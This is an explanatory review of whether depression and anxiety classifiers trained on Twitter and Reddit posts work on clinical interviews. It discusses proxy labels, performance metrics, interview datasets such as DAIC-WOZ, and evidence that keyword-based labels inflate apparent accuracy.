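# Whether mental health classifiers trained on social media posts work on clinical interviews and patients

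## How the classifiers are built and what clinical assessment measures

A mental health classifier is a program that estimates from samples of a person's language whether that person has a condition such as depression, an anxiety disorder or schizophrenia. Since about 2013, researchers have trained many classifiers on public posts from Twitter, Reddit and similar sites, often hoping to help clinicians find people who need care. These posts are plentiful and cheap to collect, but the people who wrote them chose to post, often about their own illness. A clinic or screening programme would use the classifier on people who made no such choice, so a classifier that distinguishes well between groups of Twitter users could still be useless for assessing patients.

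Researchers disagree about how likely the classifiers are to work on clinical interviews and patients. Some expect the signs of distress to carry over, because depression changes a person's choice of words wherever they write or speak. Others think the classifiers mostly detect talk about illness, which distinguishes people who discuss a diagnosis online but may be absent in a patient who never mentions one. Still others think the models can become useful in the clinic, but only after researchers adapt them with clinical data.

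### One classifier, step by step

Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019) built several classifiers for schizophrenia using methods that were standard in the field at the time, and documented each step in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*.

The researchers first chose which people to count as ill. For one classifier, they took the followers of a Twitter account run by a support organisation for people with schizophrenia and their caregivers. They kept the 861 who posted in English and had usable data, treated all of them as having schizophrenia, and downloaded their posts from 2014.

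To form a control group they could treat as healthy, the researchers drew a random sample of public tweets, collected the posts of the users who wrote them, and excluded anyone who had mentioned schizophrenia. From the rest, they chose 539 controls who most resembled the followers in number of posts, language, follower count and number of accounts followed. The matching did not directly cover age, sex or an interest in mental health as a topic.

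A statistical model cannot take in raw text, so the third step turns each user into a fixed list of numbers. The team found the 500 most frequent words and short phrases (up to three words) in the posts, after dropping web addresses and filler words such as "the". Each phrase got a score for each user by a scheme known as TF-IDF, which in its usual form is

score = (how often the user wrote the phrase) × log(number of users ÷ number of users who wrote it at all)

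so that a phrase everybody uses counts for little. They added some 50 further numbers from Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program with word lists for psychological and grammatical categories such as anxiety, anger or first-person pronouns. LIWC reports how much of a person's text falls into each category. Every user was now a row of 550 numbers, which the team then thinned out by statistical tests.

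Then came training. The model that worked best was logistic regression, which multiplies each number x by a weight b, adds up the products, and squeezes the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Training searches for weights that bring p close to 1 for the users labelled ill and close to 0 for the controls, with a penalty on large weights to discourage fitting chance patterns. Nothing in this procedure is specific to schizophrenia, so the weights will fit whatever separates the two groups, including an interest in the illness.

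Last, the team used cross-validation to test the model on users it had not trained on. In this method, researchers split the data into equal parts, train on all but one, test on the remaining part, and repeat until they have tested on every part. The followers' classifier classified 89% of users correctly. This kind of result measures internal validity, which is performance on held-out data from the same source as the training data. External validity is performance on people or settings the training data did not come from. To measure it, Ernala and colleagues set aside 20 patients and 9 healthy volunteers whose status clinicians had established by examination. In *Voice-Based Screening of Depression and Anxiety Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning*, Muntean-Codrea, Nemeș and colleagues (2026) define an external test more strictly, as one on a second, independently collected dataset that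 shares no participants, collection site or collection period with the first. Only 32% of the voice classifier evaluations in their review included such a test.

Other teams' methods vary widely. *Methods in predictive techniques for mental health status on social media* (Chancellor and De Choudhury, 2020) reviewed 75 studies from 2013 to 2018, in which the number of features ranged from 7 to more than 15,000. In 25 of the studies, the program classified posts rather than people, and the researchers inferred the author's state from the post.

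The larger change since then is in the third step. *AI Models for Depressive Disorder Detection and Diagnosis* (Macky Aleagha, Zohari and Haghir Chehreghani, 2025) describes a shift towards language models such as BERT, which learn from large amounts of general text before being applied to mental health data. These models use context to represent words as numbers, so "blue" gets different numbers in a post about paint and a post about mood. Researchers can fine-tune the model on labelled users, or they can describe the task to a large language model and ask for a judgement without training it on labelled users. They still need labels to check whether those judgements are right.

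### Where the labels come from

A proxy label is a substitute for a diagnosis, which researchers infer from a person's online behaviour. The loosest kind is an affiliation label, given to people who follow a support account or join a forum such as Reddit's r/depression. A self-report label requires a public statement, typically "I was diagnosed with depression". Some teams also have a clinician judge whether the statement looks genuine. A questionnaire label, by contrast, comes from the person's score on a validated self-report scale, so it requires their cooperation. A clinical label requires a clinician's diagnosis or a structured diagnostic interview.

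Research on mental health in online posts predates the classifiers. Owen (2024), in *AI for Analyzing Mental Health Disorders Among Social Media Users*, traces it to 1999, when psychiatrists monitored a Norwegian health forum by hand. One of the best-known early classifiers took its labels from a questionnaire rather than a proxy. De Choudhury, Gamon and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting Depression via Social Media*, paid online workers 90 cents each to fill in the CES-D, a 20-item depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 60, and asked for their Twitter names. Quality checks and limits on the date of onset reduced the 1,583 respondents to 476. Using a cut-off of 22, the team put 171 of them in the depressed class and 305 in the other, and their classifier reached 70% accuracy from posts that predated the onset of depression. As the paper describes the sample, all 476 had reported a diagnosis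 with an onset in the preceding year or so. If that is right, almost two thirds of the people with a recent self-reported diagnosis did not score as depressed, so a self-report label and a questionnaire label can disagree about most of the people in a sample. Such a gap is plausible because the CES-D asks about the past week and people recover.

Surveys are slow, so Coppersmith, Dredze and Harman (2014), in *Quantifying Mental Health Signals in Twitter*, looked for people who had stated their diagnoses publicly. They searched a large collection of tweets for phrases such as "I was diagnosed with X", then read the matches and discarded jokes and quotations. After checking only half of the matches, they had 441 users with a stated diagnosis of depression. They used 5,728 random users as controls. They acknowledged that the method finds only people who speak publicly about a private matter,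 that it does not verify the diagnosis, and that the controls probably included hundreds of people with one of the conditions under study. However, they argued that few people would announce a diagnosis they did not have, given the stigma.

Researchers went on to apply the method to larger datasets. Owen lists a 2017 Reddit dataset with 9,210 users who stated a depression diagnosis and 107,274 controls, and a 2018 one, SMHD, that covers several conditions, with 14,139 users for depression, 8,783 for anxiety and 1,331 for schizophrenia. eRisk, a series of public competitions in which teams try to detect risk early from a user's history of posts, also uses Reddit data. Its 2021 edition went beyond proxy labels by including 80 users who had completed the Beck Depression Inventory, another self-report scale. Researchers still use self-reported diagnoses as labels with newer models. *Prompt-based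 mental health screening from social media text* (2024), also on Owen's list, applies large language models to posts from 1,684 Twitter users who reported their own depression diagnosis and 11,788 controls.

*A Collaborative Approach to Identifying Social Media Markers of Schizophrenia* (Birnbaum, Ernala and colleagues, 2017) introduced clinician checks, with experts appraising the accounts of 671 Twitter users who claimed a schizophrenia diagnosis. When Ernala and colleagues repeated this, two psychiatrists read each user's statement along with the ten posts before it and the ten after. They judged 153 of the 635 self-reports genuine, about a quarter. Such a check removes many doubtful accounts, but it is still an opinion about a stranger's posts. According to Owen's review, Birnbaum's team acknowledged that nobody can truly confirm such a diagnosis without the person's health records.

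Few datasets have labels that come from outside the posts. Di Cara (2023), in *Methodologies for Monitoring Mental Health on Twitter*, examined 119 datasets and found 16 that did, mostly using questionnaires or people's own accounts of when they were ill. In 80 datasets, researchers had found their cases by keywords or self-disclosure. Only one of the 75 studies that Chancellor and De Choudhury reviewed took its labels from diagnostic codes in medical records.

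### What a diagnostic interview adds

A screening test is a cheap test that a health service gives to many people, most of them well, to decide who should get a fuller assessment. A diagnosis is the conclusion of that assessment. A fair number of false alarms is acceptable in screening if someone competent follows them up.

*Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research* (Shani and Stade, 2025) describes the gold standard for diagnosis as an interview that a clinician conducts in a set format, such as the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM-5 (SCID). DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's manual of diagnostic criteria, defines major depression as requiring an episode of at least two weeks, with clear changes in mood, thinking and bodily functions that cause significant distress or impairment. The interviewer therefore asks how long the low mood has lasted and whether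 the person is still managing at work and at home. The interviewer also asks about other explanations, such as a drug, a thyroid disorder, or a past manic episode that would point to bipolar disorder instead. Somebody who posts at 3 a.m. that they can't sleep and everything is pointless may be describing one bad night or the fourth month of an illness, and a researcher working from archived tweets can't ask them which it is.

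Questionnaires fall in between. The PHQ-8 asks how often eight symptoms have bothered the person over the past two weeks. Each answer scores 0 to 3, and a total of 10 or more usually counts as a positive screen. (The PHQ-9 adds a question on thoughts of death or self-harm.) The total takes no account of cause, so a physical illness alone can produce a score of 12 from the four items on sleep, tiredness, appetite and concentration. Shani and Stade point out that self-report depression scales may pick up general distress or anxiety, and that the PHQ-9, a tool for primary care, has low specificity in specialist mental health services. They criticize proxies more strongly, noting that even when researchers ask people directly about past depression diagnoses, the answers agree only modestly with diagnostic interviews.

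Muntean-Codrea and colleagues note, however, that clinical interviews require trained staff and a lot of time, and that two clinicians may rate the same person differently. Depression also varies in degree, so any yes-or-no label, including a clinician's, depends on a somewhat arbitrary cutoff. Cutoffs vary even between studies that use the same scale, and Di Cara found that some set the CES-D threshold for depression at 22 and others at 30.

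### Measures of performance

Ernala and colleagues also trained a classifier on posts by patients with a clinical label and tested it on a small held-out group of 29 people.

| | Flagged as ill | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Patients (20) | 14 | 6 |
| Healthy controls (9) | 1 | 8 |

Sensitivity is the share of ill people the classifier flags, here 14 of 20, or 0.70. Specificity is the share of well people it does not flag, 8 of 9, or 0.89. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition, 14 of 15, or 0.93. (Computer scientists call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision".) Accuracy is the share of all people it classifies correctly, 22 of 29, or 0.76.

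F1, the figure that papers in this field often lead with, is the harmonic mean of positive predictive value and sensitivity, and is 0.80 here. A program that flagged all 29 people would have an F1 of 0.82, because most of the people in this test were ill. F1 also depends on the base rate, the share of people in a population who have the condition. If the same classifier, with the same sensitivity and specificity, were tested on 20 patients and 180 healthy people, it would flag 14 patients and 20 healthy people. Its positive predictive value would drop to 0.41 and its F1 to 0.52.

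Sensitivity and specificity also depend on where researchers set the threshold on p. Coppersmith and colleagues could identify 48% of the users who said they had depression if they accepted false alarms for 10% of controls, or 68% if they accepted 20%. The AUC summarizes performance over all possible thresholds. It is the chance that the classifier scores a random ill person above a random well person, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The base rate does not affect the AUC, which makes it the fairest of these measures for comparing datasets, but one can infer little from a good AUC about how many flagged people are ill. The classifier in the table had an AUC of 0.82.

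### DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC

Researchers who test a classifier on interviews often use two English datasets from the University of Southern California's Institute for Creative Technologies (USC ICT). Both belong to a larger collection that USC ICT gathered while building an automated interviewer. Gratch, Artstein and Lucas (2014) presented the collection in *The Distress Analysis Interview Corpus of human and computer interviews*.

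The smaller one has 189 sessions of 7 to 33 minutes, 16 on average, according to USC ICT's *DAIC-WOZ Database*. The participant talks to Ellie, an animated figure on a screen, while a human operator in another room controls what Ellie says ("WOZ" stands for Wizard of Oz). The extended version, E-DAIC, adds sessions in which Ellie runs without an operator. *AVEC 2019 Workshop and Challenge* (2019), which describes a competition that used the data, reports a total of 275 participants and 73 hours. The competition's organisers split the participants into training, development and test sets, which *Do Depressive Facial Patterns Transfer Across Cultures and Contexts?* (2026) lists as 163, 56 and 56 people. The test set contains only interviews without an operator, while the other two contain both kinds.

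The labels for what USC ICT calls clinical interviews come from questionnaires. *DAIC-WOZ Depression Database*, USC ICT's documentation for the smaller set, classifies participants as depressed if they score 10 or more on the PHQ-8, and studies of E-DAIC use the same rule. By that rule, E-DAIC has about 3.2 non-depressed participants for each depressed one. USC ICT's *E-DAIC Depression Database* also supplies scores on a checklist for post-traumatic stress disorder and the answers to each PHQ-8 question, which let researchers study single symptoms such as poor sleep.

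The participants were volunteers, not patients referred by a clinic. *SIGMA* (2026), which presents a recent system for estimating depression severity from interviews, describes them as adults from the general population and a veterans' population who answered online advertisements and flyers, and who filled in the PHQ-8 before they met Ellie. A classifier tested on these datasets therefore predicts how a volunteer has just answered a questionnaire. Muntean-Codrea and colleagues considered this insufficient for a review of clinical readiness, and excluded studies whose only labels came from self-administered scales such as the PHQ-8.

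## The case that signs of distress in posts carry over to the clinic

The argument that these signs carry over starts from two theories of how depression affects thinking, both described in *Linguistic features in depression* (Tølbøll, 2019). Tom Pyszczynski and Jeff Greenberg proposed in 1987 that people who lose an important source of self-esteem, such as a parent or partner, can get stuck measuring themselves against standards they cannot reach. Their attention stays on themselves, so they should say "I", "me" and "my" more often than other people do. Aaron Beck argued in 1967 that depressed people filter out whatever does not fit a negative view of themselves, the world and the future, so they should use more negative emotion words and fewer positive ones. Neither prediction depends on where the person is talking or writing. If both theories are right, a classifier that learned these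 habits from tweets has learned something about depression, and people should show the same habits when they talk to a doctor.

Posts are plentiful, and people often write them before they look for help. That matters because general practitioners recognise only about half of the cases of depression they see, according to research Tølbøll cites. Owen describes a study in which Moreno and colleagues searched Facebook in 2009 and 2010 for first-year students whose updates mentioned symptoms of depression, and screened those who agreed. Students who displayed symptoms were more than twice as likely to be at risk of depression, yet they were reluctant to seek help in person. De Choudhury and colleagues' classifier used even earlier posts, written before the depression began.

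### Pronouns and emotion words across settings

Researchers have tested the first-person pronoun in more settings than any other marker. *A Meta-Analysis of Correlations Between Depression and First Person Singular Pronoun Use* (Edwards and Holtzman, 2017) pooled 21 correlations, many of them unpublished, and found the same link in published and unpublished data, so journals' preference for positive results probably doesn't fully explain it. According to *Language, Speech, and Facial Expression Features for Artificial Intelligence–Based Detection*, a review of earlier reviews, Edwards and Holtzman also suggest that the link is equally present in written and spoken, private and public, and clinical and non-clinical language. *Depression, negative emotionality, and self-referential language* (2019) pooled data from six laboratories and found the link except when people were talking or writing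 about something impersonal.

Tølbøll's meta-analysis covers essays, diaries, therapy sessions, interviews and recordings of everyday life. It includes only studies whose participants completed an accepted depression measure, so its results do not rest on proxy labels. Depressed people used more first-person singular pronouns than controls, with an average difference of 0.44 standard deviations (Cohen's d). They also used more negative emotion words (d = 0.72) and fewer positive ones (d = −0.38), though Tølbøll found signs that publication bias had inflated the figure for negative words. Whether people wrote or spoke made no detectable difference. This is good evidence that the pronoun difference appears in many kinds of language, but weaker evidence that it appears on social media, because only two of the pronoun studies in Tølbøll's tables used online posts.

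The best clinical evidence comes from Stade, Ungar and colleagues (2023), in *Depression and Anxiety Have Distinct and Overlapping Language Patterns*. They recruited 486 people in Philadelphia, 228 of them in a major depressive episode, and trained interviewers rated the severity of each person's depression and generalized anxiety. The study analyzed what participants said at the start of the interview, before any diagnostic questions, when they described their recent problems in about 900 words on average. More severely ill people used more first-person pronouns and more negative emotion words. Together, the language features accounted for 14% of the variation in the severity that depression and anxiety share.

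Arseniev-Koehler, Mozgai and Scherer (2018), in *What type of happiness are you looking for?*, analysed 698 interviews from the larger collection that includes DAIC-WOZ. *Linguistic Variables and Gender Differences Within a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service* covers children and adolescents who wrote to counsellors. The table gives the correlation (r) between first-person singular pronouns and depression in each study. An r of 0 means no relation and an r of 1 means a perfect one. The square of r is the share of variation in one measure that the other explains.

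| Language | Sample | r | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, 21 correlations | 3,758 people | 0.13 | Edwards and Holtzman |
| Mixed, six laboratories | 4,754 people | 0.10 | *Depression, negative emotionality, and self-referential language* |
| Mixed, severity of depression | 12 studies | 0.19 | Tølbøll |
| Opening of a diagnostic interview | 486 people | 0.23 (depression and anxiety combined) | Stade and colleagues |
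| Interview with an on-screen interviewer | 698 people | 0.13 | Arseniev-Koehler and colleagues |
| Youth chat counselling | 6,962 people | 0.08 | *Linguistic Variables and Gender Differences Within a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service* |

The correlations are all in the direction the optimists predicted, but they are all small. An r of 0.13 explains less than 2% of the variation in depression. Even Tølbøll's d of 0.44 means only that a random depressed person uses more first-person pronouns than a random control about 62% of the time, if the rates follow a bell curve.

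The evidence for anxiety is less settled. The correlation in the youth counselling chats was −0.01. Stade and colleagues found that pronoun use was more closely linked to depression than to anxiety, while *From the p-Factor to Cognitive Content* reports the opposite.

The link between depression and saying "I" may also depend on language. *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* found no link between pronouns and the severity of depression in Korean-speaking patients with bipolar disorder, possibly because Korean speakers often leave out "I". Negative emotion words did increase. Most of the research could not have revealed such differences. *From linguistic analyses to large language models* (2026) reviewed 180 studies of language in depression and found that 64% of the samples were in English. Only about a fifth of the studies used gold-standard diagnostic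 tools.

The main recent evidence against the view that signs of distress in posts carry over to the clinic is an experiment. In *A randomised cross over trial examining the linguistic markers of depression*, O'Dea, Batterham and colleagues (2025) asked 218 Australian adults for eight kinds of text over nine weeks, in varying order. The tasks included copying out text messages they had sent, writing imaginary social media posts, keeping diaries and describing a picture. None of the 113 language features measured correlated consistently with depression or anxiety. Sadness words had a correlation of 0.26 with depression when the team combined each person's imaginary posts, but 0.18, 0.08, 0.21 and 0.05 in the four separate rounds. First-person singular pronouns had no significant correlation in any task.

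This trial does not refute the meta-analyses. With 218 people and a correction for testing 113 features, it would usually have missed a correlation as small as 0.13. Everyone also had at least moderate symptoms when they joined, which narrows the range of scores and weakens correlations. The results are more discouraging for using the markers in practice. The best models explained only 8% of the variation in depressive symptoms, and many of the people a mental health service assesses will have symptoms too.

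### From Reddit posts to 35 interviews

Utsa (2026) examined the same set of linguistic markers in social media posts and in interviews in *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features*. Utsa trained the classifier on 286,994 Reddit posts, half from forums such as r/Anxiety and r/socialanxiety and half from general forums such as r/AskReddit and r/CasualConversation. The forum a post came from served as a proxy label for anxiety.

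Utsa reduced each post to 13 numbers. Six were sentiment scores from VADER and TextBlob, two programs that rate how positive, negative or subjective a text is. Two measured first-person singular pronouns, as a count and as a rate per hundred words. The other five covered characters, words, average word length, punctuation and emojis. A logistic regression trained on posts from 70% of the users classified posts from the rest with an AUC of 0.95 and an F1 of 0.89. Utsa notes that the control posts lacked consistent user identifiers, so some control users may have appeared in both the training and test data.

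The rate of first-person pronouns had the largest weight, +4.11, followed by neutral wording at −2.65. A model with only the two pronoun features still had an F1 of 0.87. Utsa takes this as evidence that the classifier detects self-focused attention rather than vocabulary. To check, Utsa masked words such as "anxious" and "panic", which appeared in 72% of the anxiety posts and 0.7% of the controls, and F1 fell by less than one percentage point. But the classifier never used individual words as features, so masking could affect it only indirectly, mostly through the sentiment scores. The choice of controls could also explain the pronoun result. People go to r/Anxiety to describe their own troubles and to r/AskReddit to ask strangers questions, so even a calm person would probably write "I" more often in r/Anxiety.

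Utsa also tested early detection, with an F1 of 0.88 using only a user's first three posts. However, the control "users" in this test were artificial, made by stringing posts together in date order.

For the clinical comparison, Utsa used 35 transcripts from DAIC-WOZ, 17 from people with elevated PHQ-8 scores and 18 from people below the cut-off. *Disentangling the Interpretive and Predictive Roles of LIWC* (2026) reports that the full dataset has 56 people above the cut-off and 133 below it, and Utsa does not explain why the comparison used so few. The labels come from the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire, although the abstract describes the participants as having diagnosed anxiety disorders. Utsa acknowledges later in the paper that the comparison concerns general distress.

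Speech has no emojis, which left 12 features. Utsa compared the average of each feature between the distressed and the control group, separately on Reddit and in the interviews:

| Features | Same direction in both settings? | Significant in both? |
|---|---|---|
| Negative sentiment, positive sentiment, polarity | Yes | Yes |
| First-person rate, first-person count | Yes | No |
| Neutral sentiment, compound sentiment, subjectivity, average word length | Yes | No |
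| Punctuation, characters, words | No | No |

Utsa presents the nine matches out of 12 as 75% consistency, but this count is weak evidence that anything carried over. If each feature had an even chance of matching and the features were independent, nine or more matches would occur about 7% of the time (299 of the 4,096 possible outcomes). But the features are far from independent, because a text with more words has more characters, and VADER's positive, negative and neutral scores are shares of the same text. If the 12 features behaved like four independent groups of three, with each group always matching or failing together, nine or more matches would occur 31% of the time.

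The three significant sentiment features are better evidence. Utsa reports differences of 0.78 to 0.92 standard deviations, but these are probably overestimates, because in a sample of 35 only differences of about 0.7 or more reach significance. Arseniev-Koehler and colleagues used 20 times as many interviews from the same collection and found that PHQ-8 scores had a correlation of only 0.09 with negative emotion words, though it was 0.25 with sadness words. Their tools differed from Utsa's, but a gap this wide suggests that the small sample exaggerated the effect.

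The classifier's strongest feature, the rate of first-person pronouns, did not differ significantly between the groups in the interviews. If the true difference were Tølbøll's 0.44, a comparison of 17 people with 18 would detect it only about one time in four. The interviews therefore provide little support for this feature, but they don't rule out a difference.

Utsa gives no accuracy, sensitivity or AUC for the classifier on the 35 participants' interviews. It reports only comparisons of one feature at a time.

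### Recurring markers and working classifiers

Optimists often conflate two claims. The first is that a difference between groups recurs, such as distressed people saying "I" more than others in interviews as well as in posts. The second, which requires much more, is that a classifier can still tell which individuals are ill using the weights and threshold it learned from posts.

Imagine a classifier with a single feature, the percentage of a person's words that are first-person singular pronouns. It flags anyone above 7%, which worked well on posts. In an interview, everybody talks about themselves because the interviewer asks them to. Suppose the rates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points in every group:

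| | Average rate, ill | Average rate, well | Ill people flagged | Well people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 10% | 4% | 93% | 7% |
| Interviews | 11% | 10% | 98% | 93% |

The marker recurs in interviews, where ill people still average higher than well people, but the classifier flags almost everyone. A researcher with labelled interviews could partly correct this by moving the threshold to 10.5%, which would flag 60% of the ill and 40% of the well. No threshold can do much better because the two groups overlap heavily in interviews, where the AUC is 0.64, compared with 0.98 on posts.

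A real classifier has several weights, and each can be wrong in a new setting. Utsa's classifier gives longer texts a higher anxiety score, with a weight of +0.68 for the number of words, but the distressed people in the interviews spoke less than the others. The difference in length between posts and interviews is a bigger problem. The average Reddit post had about 95 words, and the classifier measures length in standard deviations from that average. If the standard deviation were 100 words, a 900-word interview would be eight standard deviations above the average, and its length alone would multiply the odds of an "anxious" label by more than 200. A researcher could avoid this by cutting the transcript into pieces the size of a post, but would still have to check that the classifier worked on the pieces.

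Some trained models still work, at least partly, in a new setting. In *Different Affordances on Facebook and SMS Text Messaging Do Not Impede Generalization*, Liu, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) tested models that other researchers had trained on Facebook posts to predict questionnaire scores. They applied the models unchanged to Facebook posts and text messages from the same 120 people. For depression, the correlation between a word-based model's estimates and PHQ-9 scores was 0.36 on Facebook and 0.29 on text messages. For a model built on RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, it fell from 0.25 to 0.08. Neither drop was statistically significant, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the models generalize. But with 120 people, even a drop from 0.25 to 0.08 was not significant, so the result does not establish that the models predicted equally well on text messages. A correlation also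 stays the same if every estimate rises by the same amount, so it would not show the threshold problem in the example above.

Even within a single setting, a marker can differ between depressed and non-depressed patients on average but barely help identify which individuals are depressed. *Depression Detection at the Point of Care* (Chen, Bedmutha and colleagues, 2026) analysed recordings of 1,108 American primary care visits from 2002 to 2006; 253 of the patients scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9. First-person singular pronouns made up 6.92% of the depressed patients' words and 6.53% of the others', a statistically significant difference in the direction optimists expect. The team then trained a logistic regression on all the LIWC features of the patients' speech. When tested on other patients from the same study, it had an AUC of 0.557, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

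Newer models perform better on the same recordings. GPT-OSS, an open-weight large language model from OpenAI, reached an AUC of 0.736 on the patients' words without training on the visits, so their speech contained useful information that word counts had missed. But it did just as well on the clinicians' words alone, with an AUC of 0.743. Chen and colleagues suggest that clinicians unconsciously adapt their language to depressed patients. A simpler possibility is that patients and clinicians were already talking about depression in many of these visits.

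## The case that the classifiers detect talk about illness, not illness

Patients and doctors have good reason to talk about depression during a visit, but such talk creates a problem in a dataset of public posts because researchers often used it to decide who was ill. For example, a team may search Twitter for "I was diagnosed with depression", count the people who wrote it as cases, and then train a classifier to recognise those people from their posts. This method is circular, because the classifier can score well by finding people who write about illness. It would then miss people who hide their illness or don't know they have it. A screening programme most needs to find these people, since somebody who announces a diagnosis has usually seen a doctor already.

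Many teams delete the posts in which users state their diagnosis, so that the classifier can't rely on those statements. But someone who announces a diagnosis probably also writes about medication, therapy and bad weeks in other posts. They may also be unusually willing to discuss private matters in public, whether or not they are currently ill. A classifier can use these habits to distinguish them from other users. Testing it on held-out users from the same dataset won't reveal this, because those users were labeled in the same way.

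### One group of people, two labels

A direct test would keep the people, the posts and the type of classifier the same and change only the label. *Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and non-specific predictions* (Kelley, Ní Mhaonaigh and colleagues, 2022) came very close to this.

The study covered 1,006 adult Twitter users, who did not need to have mentioned depression online to take part. The researchers recruited most of them through an online work platform for €2.50 each. Every participant filled in nine questionnaires, on depression, generalised anxiety, social anxiety, obsessive-compulsive disorder, eating disorders, alcohol abuse, apathy, impulsivity and schizotypy (personality traits that resemble mild symptoms of schizophrenia). The researchers then collected up to a year of each person's tweets, retweets and likes, and used LIWC to turn them into about 90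 numbers.

The team first trained a linear model on 70% of the participants to predict their depression scores. On the other 30%, its predictions correlated with the actual scores at 0.16 and explained 2.5% of the variation. Age and gender alone explained 3.9%, and adding the text raised this only to 4.5%.

Kelley and colleagues then compared two ways of labelling participants as depressed or not. They first used the depression questionnaire's usual cut-off and trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the predictions of many decision trees. Then they ignored the questionnaire and labelled as depressed anyone with at least one post containing a word that begins with "depress", which was 44% of the participants. They deleted everything posted on the days when such a word appeared, about 2% of all days, and trained a random forest on the new labels.

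| Label | AUC | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire score above the cut-off | 0.57 | 57% | 52% | 63% |
| At least one post with a "depress" word | 0.83 | 84% | 77% | 89% |

(The paper's figure gives an AUC of 0.56 for the questionnaire label, which matches the result for all 1,006 people. The 0.57 matches the result for the 476 who wrote the most.)

The platform, participants, features and algorithm all stayed the same, so the rise in AUC from about 0.57 to 0.83 must come from the label. The only other difference is the deleted days, and deleting the most revealing posts should have made the task harder. A team that had only the keyword labels would have reported an AUC of 0.83 and might have concluded that tweets reveal depression quite well.

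The keyword label turned out to be a poor guide to depression. Its users had somewhat more severe symptoms on average, but only half of them scored above the cut-off. The accuracy, sensitivity and specificity that Kelley and colleagues report imply that roughly 45% of all participants did, so the keyword barely raised the odds. From these figures one can roughly reconstruct how a thousand such people would divide:

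| | Above the cut-off | Below the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| At least one "depress" word | 220 | 220 |
| No "depress" word | 230 | 330 |

A program that perfectly identified the people in the top row would have an AUC of 1 against the keyword label. Its sensitivity against the questionnaire would be 0.49 and its specificity 0.60, slightly worse than the weak classifier trained on the questionnaire. It would miss about half of the people above the cut-off, because they didn't use the word in any post for a year.

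The keyword classifier's high score had little to do with depression, but it is less certain that the classifier learned to recognise talk about illness in particular. One post with the keyword was enough to get the label, so people who posted a lot were more likely to get it. If people had a 2% chance of using the word on each day they posted, about 10% of those who posted on 5 days would get the label, compared with about 87% of those who posted on 100 days. Daily word count was one of the features, so the classifier may partly have been identifying people who post a lot.

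### Noisy questionnaires and short histories

A defender of the classifiers can object that the questionnaire is an imperfect measure too. Random errors in the scores would make even a good model look bad. There is a standard correction for this:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √reliability

where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is not random error. If the questionnaire's reliability were only 0.7, the correlation would rise from 0.16 to 0.19, and the text would still explain less than 4% of the variation.

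A better objection is that participants reported their symptoms on one day, whereas the posts covered the preceding year. Many people who were depressed on that day would have been well for part of that year. Kelley and colleagues acknowledge this, but cite their own earlier finding that people's use of depression-related language did not change significantly between periods of illness and wellness. That finding answers the objection, but it also makes such language less promising for detecting the onset of an episode.

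Kelley's participants also wrote little. They averaged about 1,170 posts, including likes, compared with about 4,530 posts in De Choudhury and colleagues' study, and the least prolific had written 43 words. When Kelley and colleagues compared equally large groups of users, raising the minimum from five days of posts to 500 words increased the explained variation from 1.0% to 3.4%, although the results in between were erratic. The model explained 4.3% among the quarter of users with the most posts, but for the two least active quarters it did worse than guessing the average score. The 2.5% therefore probably understates what is possible with prolific users, but a clinic also has to assess people who seldom post.

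Twitter may also be an unusually poor source. Kelley and colleagues mention evidence that Facebook is more predictive, which fits the stronger correlation Liu and colleagues found there. Better models might also extract more from the same tweets, as large language models did from recordings of primary care visits. These are good reasons not to treat 2.5% as an upper limit, but they don't make results based on keyword labels more valid, because a stronger model would presumably also be better at finding people who use the keywords.

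### One signal for many conditions

Kelley and colleagues also applied the model they had trained on depression scores to the other eight questionnaires:

| Questionnaire | Variation the depression model explained |
|---|---|
| Generalised anxiety | 4.1% |
| Schizotypy | 3.5% |
| Depression | 2.5% |
| Social anxiety | 2.5% |
| Eating disorders | 1.1% |
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder | 1.1% |
| Apathy | 0.8% |
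| Alcohol abuse, impulsivity | none |

The model predicted generalised anxiety and schizotypy at least as well as the condition it was trained to predict. Most studies could not have found this, because they compare people who have one condition with healthy controls.

The pronoun "I" was no more specific to depression. When the team repeatedly trained a separate model for each questionnaire, 66% of the depression models used first-person singular pronouns, compared with 96% of the schizotypy models and nearly all of the models for eating disorders and generalised anxiety. After the team combined the questionnaires into three broad symptom dimensions and removed the overlap between them, first-person pronouns were most closely associated with compulsivity and intrusive thoughts, and anger words with anxious depression. These results count somewhat against Pyszczynski and Greenberg's theory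 of self-focused attention in depression.

Non-specificity does not by itself show that the model detected talk about illness. These participants' scores came from questionnaires, so the small signal does reflect symptoms of some kind, and the simplest explanation is general distress. Conditions also overlap. According to research that Kelley and colleagues cite, a patient with major depression is 8.2 times more likely to have generalised anxiety than someone without major depression. Non-specificity could be acceptable in a programme that only identifies who needs to talk to a clinician, but not in one used to decide which treatment to offer.

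The overlap raises a question about studies that report clear differences between conditions. Kelley and colleagues discuss one that found more use of "they" and "them" in schizophrenia forums than in other mental health forums. This could be a sign of delusions of persecution, but it could also reflect what people discuss in those forums, and the same people might write quite differently elsewhere. In earlier work that the paper cites, researchers identified people by their forum membership but analysed only their posts in other forums, and the classifiers did substantially worse.

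### Moving a classifier to another dataset

A classifier that has learned to detect depression should still work on depressed people in another team's dataset. Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020), in *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, tested depression classifiers across several platforms and found a "substantial loss" in performance when they moved a classifier from one platform to another. They also found several confounding factors that could lead researchers to overestimate how well their classifiers work. The project's code repository, *emnlp 2020 mental health generalization*, lists two Twitter datasets and three Reddit datasets.

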